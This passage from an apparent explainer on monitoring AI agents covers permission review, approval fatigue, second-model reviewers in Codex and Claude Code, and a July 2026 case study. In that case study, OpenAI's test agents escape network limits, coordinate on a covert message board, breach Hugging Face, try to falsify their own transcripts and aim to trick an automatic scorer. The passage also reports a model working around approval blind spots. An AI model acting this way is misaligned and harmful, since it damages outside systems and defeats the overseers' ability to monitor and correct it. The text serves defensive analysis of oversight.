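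A sensible first step for the office manager's tickets is to hold all replies to unfamiliar addresses. This stops the leak within seconds and lets the agent keep answering most customers. The manager can then limit the lookups while engineers work on the agent's instructions.

### What needs review beforehand

An organisation can review an action afterwards if someone can undo it, or if the harm builds up slowly enough for staff to respond in time. Suppose the shop's staff take 20 minutes to respond to an alert. In that time, an agent making one lookup per second could read 1,200 records, which is bad but perhaps tolerable because the data is still inside the company. Emailing all 1,200 records would take a second, and nobody could take the email back. The shop can therefore review lookups afterwards but needs to check some emails before they are sent.

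Anthropic sorts Claude Code's actions in a similar way. Reading and searching files need no review because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also need none, since the user can inspect and reverse them through version control, which stores earlier versions of the files. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer need a check first unless a narrow rule already allows them. An alert afterwards would have been of little use in one case inside the company, where an agent tried to shut down programs in roughly 2,000 places on a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

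A small design change can sometimes make an action reversible. If the shop's mail server held each of the agent's replies for ten minutes before sending it, an analyst or a slower detector could still cancel it. Few customers would notice the delay, and fewer emails would need advance approval.

### How readily people approve requests

Holding an action for approval helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command. However, they may also reject a plan because they prefer another design.

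In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline called approval fatigue. The automated reviewer did no worse in long sessions. It let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those, so having them check the commands it let through would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

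Frequent permission requests also lead people to bypass them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that allow certain commands in advance. Many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command that began with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it can write.

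A person's approval is therefore most useful when requests are few and substantial. A supervisor at the shop who had to approve every reply would soon stop reading them. If the software held back only the replies that contained another customer's details, she might see five a day and could compare each with its ticket.

### Review by a second model

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced most of these requests with a check by a second AI model. In OpenAI's system, called auto-review, Codex works in a sandbox and must request permission to do something outside it, such as contact a blocked website. A separate agent decides in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for developers, stresses that this changes who reviews a request and gives the agent no new permissions.

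Anthropic's equivalent is auto mode, the two-stage reviewer discussed earlier. When a user turns it on, Claude Code suspends any standing rule that lets the agent run arbitrary programs, because commands allowed by that rule would skip the reviewer.

| | Auto-review in Codex | Auto mode in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the reviewer receives | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and results | User's messages and tool calls |
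| After a refusal | The agent must find a safer way or ask the user | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
| After repeated refusals | The software interrupts the agent after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The user takes over approvals after 3 in a row or 20 in a session; with no user present, the run ends |
| Refusals of apparently harmless actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 0.4% of employees' tool calls |
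| Harmful actions missed | 9.7% of artificial oversteps | 17% of 52 real oversteps |

The error rates do not show which system is better. OpenAI's test used artificial oversteps, which may be easier to recognise than real ones. OpenAI also counted refusals of user-approved actions as false positives, but since users approve nearly everything, some of those refusals may have been right. Trębacz and colleagues report that auto-review caught 99.3% of artificial attacks that used hidden instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when they included deletions and tampering, although they considered most of the additional misses minor.

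The two companies give their reviewers different evidence. Codex's reviewer can read tool results, so it can check whether a job number came from a real query, but hidden instructions in those results could mislead it. Anthropic's reviewer never reads tool results, so it cannot check whether the agent found the number or made it up. A separate detector scans tool results for hidden instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

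Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 scenarios of this sort, each run ten times. Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time even without the reviewer, so this result reflects the models' own resistance much more than the effect of auto mode. OpenAI has updated auto-review since the test.

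Agents that delegate work need an extra check because the main agent's instructions to a helper agent look like a user's request to a reviewer that reads only the helper's run. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It reviews the helper's actions again before the results go back, because the helper may have read something that misled it.

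Neither system reviews everything. Auto-review does not review actions inside the sandbox, and Claude Code's check does not cover edits inside the project folder. A reviewer that considers one request at a time can also miss where a series of requests is leading. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a long-running model that had learned to work around blind spots in an approval system. OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the whole run. According to OpenAI, this monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

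### How much reaches a person

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to auto-review, which approved 713 and refused seven.
- After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue.
- After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

People therefore received three requests instead of 720. The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful, so it is evidence of a light workload but not of a low miss rate. The counts would also differ for an agent with a stricter sandbox.

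OpenAI also has monitors that read its agents' written reasoning and can flag work that never triggers a request. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors covered "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents before July 2026, and many of its largest training runs. They did not cover the evaluations that led to the break-in.

Published workloads are hard to compare because companies count different things. OpenAI's snapshot starts from actions, Salesforce's figures from prompts and Intezer's from alerts. An organisation that wants to judge its own system should count the same unit at every stage and record how many cases sent to human reviewers turned out to be real.

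### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

The break-in led OpenAI to set time limits for its responders. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the company's technical report on the incident describe the procedure:

1. When the monitoring system detects concerning activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour of the day or night. They can end the run immediately.
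3. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the last rule, uncertainty about a severe alert should now lead to a pause. In June, the staff were similarly unsure, but the evaluation continued because they saw no need to stop it.

Whether such a rule makes sense elsewhere depends on costs. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the further harm if the agent keeps running, and C the cost of a pause. If pausing prevents all of that harm, it is the cheaper choice on average when p × H > C, or

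p > C / H

If an hour's pause costs the shop €200 in delayed replies and a leak of customer data would cost €100,000, pausing is worthwhile when an alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. In the base-rate example, only 0.1% of the detector's alerts are real, so pausing for every alert would not be worthwhile. But if a few minutes of checking rule out nearly all the false alerts, the rest will easily pass the threshold. OpenAI's 30 minutes allow time for this check.

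The limits are loose for a fast agent. If both steps take their full 30 minutes, an agent making one lookup per second could read 3,600 records in the hour after detection. The 30-minute notice is also only a goal, and the pause depends on people following the rule. OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automatic shutdown would remove the delay, but every false alarm that reached the threshold would stop legitimate work.

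OpenAI's report also describes plans to define more clearly what staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The plan specifies who may pause an activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to outsiders and approve a restart. New tools will let responders halt every evaluation of a given type at once, because a fault in one run may be present in many others. The shop would likewise need a way to halt all forty copies of its support agent at once.

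### The computing cost of monitoring

In OpenAI's new monitor, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, available reasoning and full sequence of activity, using more computing power at each stage. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its Astra model, the monitoring also covers all other use with tools.

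OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output, although the figure varies widely between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company will not pass the cost on to customers and did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. The effect on its overall costs is therefore unknown.

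The shop could not copy this design if it rented its model from a supplier, because it would have no access to the model's internal activity. Its first stage would have to be ordinary rules and counts, which cost very little. A language model would then read the few runs they flag.

### How verdicts change baselines and rules

The shop can use an analyst's verdict to improve the system. The office manager's tickets might lead to a new rule that flags any address that receives details of several unrelated customers within a week. Staff can also keep the three runs as test cases for later versions of the agent and its detectors. After OpenAI paused its long-running model, it similarly turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations.

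A detector will do well on the cases people used to improve it, so it also needs testing on new ones. Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks on auto mode and withheld another set. After Anthropic changed auto mode, it caught about half of the withheld attacks it had missed before. It also missed about 2% of the withheld attacks it had caught before. Retesting only the earlier failures would not have revealed these new misses.

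Responding to a verdict of "harmless" takes more care. If an organisation's agents generate many routine requests, OpenAI's guide to auto-review advises adjusting the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve more. Adding one folder to those where the agent may write affects only that folder, whereas a reviewer that has learned to approve file changes more readily may approve them everywhere.

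If an analyst wrongly clears a malicious run, the system can miss the next one. In the earlier example, the support agent had never run a bulk export in 2,000 tickets, so the baseline gave an export a probability of 1/2,005, or about 11 bits of surprise. Suppose the shop raises an alert at 10 bits. A thief's ticket leads to an export, an analyst mistakes it for a finance request, and the system adds the run to the baseline. The probability of an export rises to 2/2,006, or 9.97 bits of surprise, so a second theft by the same method would raise no alert.

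Automated reviewers can make a similar mistake within a single session. Anthropic's reviewer sometimes treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. In Codex, a user who overrides a refusal approves only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the retry and may refuse it again.

Verdicts also give one-sided feedback, because a theft that raised no alert never gets a verdict. If the shop adjusts its detectors only when people complain about false alarms, it will keep making them less sensitive.

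The shop can limit the damage by keeping unresolved cases out of the baseline and giving each exemption a reason and an expiry date. It should also have a second analyst reread a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first verdict. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if the second analyst finds no mistakes in 300 alerts, up to about 1% of all closed alerts could still plausibly be wrong. For a team that closes 5,000 alerts a month, that would be up to about 50 mistaken verdicts.

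## What monitoring caught and missed in real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in closed environments with some safeguards switched off to find out the most the models could do. The agents got past the network limits, reached the internet and entered the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Monitoring tools at both companies raised alerts, but the intrusion lasted more than two days, and OpenAI took another week to connect it to its own agents.

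### OpenAI's signals and decisions

In a technical report published in August, OpenAI dates the main signals and describes what its staff did about them.

| Date | Signal | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no action |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for ways to connect | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
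| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent traffic had knocked out an internal service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | None listed | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | None listed, while agents were inside Hugging Face | None |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in, made the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
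| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of identities | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and found the link |

The internal service supplied software packages to agents in the test environments. In May, agents that were stuck on a task began leaving notes there for other agents, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. The responders who handled the June alert recognised that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. Eight days later, in early July, their finding had apparently not reached the leaders in charge of detection and response. OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to those leaders at the time.

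Staff handled the repair competently on 5 July. They preserved the service's storage, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaw and reported it to the supplier. But they seem to have treated the event as a fault in one service, when it was also evidence that these agents would look for ways around their limits. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board.

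The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore discovered the breach partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might soon have linked the breach to OpenAI themselves.

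That alert fired at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, and the agents gained more access in the meantime. By 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, and by 15:59 they had full control of a machine outside their test environment. At 16:48 they created an administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used them, but an intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring.

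Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is a fair judgement of 8 to 18 July, for which OpenAI lists no alerts, but it fits the earlier weeks less well. By 5 July OpenAI had one observation by staff and two alerts, and better detectors would have made little difference if people had responded to their alerts in the same way.

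### What counts as normal when the task is hacking

OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons for letting the evaluation continue in June, so what follows is interpretation.

A port sweep by the online shop's support agent would be alarming, because answering questions about parcels doesn't require one. But an agent told to find and exploit security flaws can be expected to scan for them, so the June alert would have looked benign. A baseline learned from earlier hacking evaluations would probably have included port sweeps too.

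That explanation accounts for the type of action but not the target. The evaluation assigned each agent a particular challenge, and none of the challenges targeted OpenAI's research network. A declared baseline could list the machines each run may contact and forbid messages between runs. An agent could then try any attack on its assigned target, but a single connection to an unlisted machine would raise an alert.

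Some invented numbers show why contact with an unlisted machine is much stronger evidence than a scan. Suppose that 80% of runs that stay within bounds include a scan, as do 90% of runs that leave them. Seeing a scan multiplies the odds that a run has left its bounds by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so it is almost worthless as evidence. If only one in 1,000 runs that stay within bounds contacts an unlisted machine, while 90% of runs that leave them do, seeing that contact multiplies the odds by 900.

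A list of approved machines would not have been enough, because it would have included the package service. Agents needed the service to install software, and they could post their notes there with the credentials OpenAI had given them. The shop's agent can also do harm with permitted steps. A rule that let agents download from the service but not upload to it would have fired much sooner, since OpenAI dates the first file that agents wrote there to 20 April, five weeks before its staff noticed anything. It is unknown how often such a rule would have fired for harmless reasons.

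OpenAI could also have watched some runs more closely than others. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion. OpenAI found both patterns afterwards, in data from the incident, so they may be weaker elsewhere. But a long run without progress is easy to detect, and giving it extra scrutiny takes little effort.

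### Weak signals at Hugging Face

Hugging Face saw many minor signals from agents whose activity was not part of any approved test. In an account published by SANS, a security training organisation, a co-author of an industry post-mortem explains that each of the agents' probes fell below the thresholds for escalation. A single failed login or blocked request is routine on a large public platform, so a person or system has to link several hundred of them to a common origin before the pattern looks unusual.

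According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records, and the correlation of several signals flagged the compromise. The company later stressed how hard this had been. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's description of the successful path as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones".

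Outside assessments of Hugging Face's later, more detailed timeline are less favourable. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several tools produced signals, but nobody raised the severity of the alerts as they should have, so the signals did not form a single picture during the attack. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* puts more of the blame on the response. It says the correlation software detected the attack but failed to get anyone's attention, and staff ignored attempts that the defences had been blocking for days.

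These accounts can all be true if the combined finding came late or carried too low a severity. However, Kaspersky sells security products, and at least one detail in its account is doubtful. It says a single key registered 181 devices without an alert, but noze says the 181 devices were already enrolled and the agents could reach them, so the number is poor evidence of a missed alert.

The breach began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also fell on weekends. Agents work through the weekend, so whoever is on call then needs the authority to stop them as well as the responsibility for answering alerts.

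Hugging Face still reacted faster than OpenAI. Without any warning from OpenAI, it cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after they first got data from one of its production machines. By then the agents had run their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking evaluations. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because investigators could not tell the evaluation's leftover code from real malware.

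### Reconstructing the attack

The investigation depended on records that Hugging Face did not originally have. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that the agents had used a machine elsewhere on the internet as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with the company's own.

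Investigators had the logs but could not easily read them, because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. noze reports that a plain search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that decoding revealed. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests full of attack commands because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

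Even a good record of the agents' actions was weak evidence of their motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the evaluation's answers. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the safety research organisation Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They told Fortune that the agents could already produce an answer to any task by the time they attacked Hugging Face, and that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it accept answers obtained by cheating. Either motive would have led to much the same commands, so the written reasoning was needed to tell them apart.

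The agents tried to alter the same transcripts, which recorded their own actions, to deceive the scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to falsify tool-call records changed the logs its graders and monitors actually use.

### What happens in half an hour

Hugging Face's detailed account is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which, as Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes, came out on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, a period of 107.8 hours. The average rate was therefore:

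17,600 / 107.8 ≈ 163 actions an hour, or about 82 every 30 minutes

This matters because OpenAI's new procedure gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they have to pause a run. The average doesn't show the large differences between days, which can be calculated from noze's daily counts.

| Day | Recovered actions | Average per 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 88 |
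| 10 July | 1,135 | 24 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 160 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 81 |
| 13 July (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 40 |

On 11 July, when the agents got in and a responder would have been deciding what to do, the rate of actions was nearly seven times as high as on the day before. These figures are minimums because they include only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. However, the first two days consisted largely of preparation outside Hugging Face's systems, and most of the 17,600 actions failed, so the number of actions doesn't measure the damage.

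According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 on 11 July. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, they had posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board for other agents to use. They first ran a command of their own on one of the machines at 16:07, eleven hours after that. If an alert had fired at 04:38, a team that took the full 30 minutes would have been too late to stop the credentials from spreading, but it could have revoked them and prevented nearly everything that followed. The 30-minute limit therefore looks reasonable for an intrusion like this one, if an alert fires at the first step.

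### Would today's monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says, based on what it calls preliminary experiments, that auto-review, a second model that checks requests from its coding agent, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Both claims are retrospective and come from the company whose agents caused the incident.

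The claim about paging is plausible. OpenAI describes the agents' reasoning as highly explicit about their attempts at deception, so a monitor that read it would have had plenty of evidence to flag. One agent had also bypassed the network limits on 9 July, two days before the breach.

But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident and has been using what it learned to improve its searches for this kind of behaviour. A detector that catches an incident its designers have studied may do much worse on a new one.

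OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for either claim, and false alarms are most likely in a hacking evaluation. Suppose OpenAI does 10,000 harmless evaluation runs in a week. A monitor that wrongly pages staff about 1% of them produces 100 pages, each with a 30-minute deadline, and the real case could easily get lost among them. The claim would be impressive at a rate of 0.01%, which produces only one page, but it means little at 1%. OpenAI also reports that the filters in its public products would have flagged the evaluation's output as unsafe. The same objection applies more strongly here, because those filters look for dangerous hacking, which is what the evaluation told the model to do.

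Staff who are paged also have to make the right decision. In June an alert fired two weeks before the breach, and staff found the correct explanation for it. If they had taken "this is an approved evaluation" as proof of a false alarm, the new 30-minute rule would have changed nothing. OpenAI also plans to treat boundary violations and unauthorised contact between agents as sufficient grounds for escalation, which is therefore at least as important as paging staff earlier.

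Flagging "most" dangerous actions may be enough for some purposes, but it makes auto-review a weak barrier against a large group of agents that pools its results. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation by METR and Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and 700 joined the attack. They shared credentials and techniques, so only one of them had to succeed at each step. If all 700 tried a step and the reviewer missed each attempt with an independent 1% probability, the chance of it stopping every one would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. The real chance is higher, because misses would not be independent and auto-review interrupts an agent after repeated refusals.

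The same reviewer would be excellent as an alarm, because it would flag hundreds of attempts and a person would need to take only one of those flags seriously.

Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. The company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and it asked METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June decision, the repair on 5 July and the response on 19 July. OpenAI also has reasons to present its current safeguards as sufficient. It sells auto-review as part of a product, and Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed it about the incident. Outsiders could test the monitor more convincingly by planting a new kind of boundary violation in some hacking evaluations and counting how many of those runs, and how many ordinary runs, it flags.

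### Other incidents

In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Axios mentions the disclosures but doesn't report how either company noticed the hacking or how long it took. The breach may have prompted them to search their older records, but this is a guess based on the timing.

More is known about an earlier case at the Chinese company Alibaba. Its researchers reportedly learned that an agent in training was misbehaving after the company's firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers. They first took it for an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in from outside, but found the cause by comparing the times of the alerts with records of what the agent had been doing. As at OpenAI on 19 July, a general security tool detected the problem before anyone studying the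 agent's behaviour did.

The incidents went wrong in different places:

| Incident | Access control | Recording | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Network limits failed, and a permitted service let agents exchange messages | Transcripts survived attempts to alter them | Alerts before and after the breach, none listed during it | Staff let the evaluation continue in June and resumed it in July |
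| Hugging Face | A shared account had administrator rights by mistake, which let the intrusion spread | Much was encoded, and some logs came from the agents' own base | Software joined weak signals, but late or with too low a severity | Slow over the weekend, then effective |
| Anthropic and Meta | Models got into real systems during tests | Not reported by Axios | Not reported by Axios | Not reported by Axios |
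| Alibaba | The agent could make connections nobody had approved | Training records identified the agent as the cause | Firewall alerts | Researchers at first suspected an ordinary security problem |

Access control failed in every row, since this kind of incident can't happen otherwise. The other columns differ more, and so do the remedies. Hugging Face needed to give combined signals a higher severity and have someone respond to them on a Saturday. OpenAI needed monitoring that covered its evaluations. But on 27 June it had an alert and a correct explanation of where the alert came from, and it had no rule that this was reason enough to stop.

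These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from large developers acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers could examine decisions like the one in June, which METR and Redwood's review did not cover.
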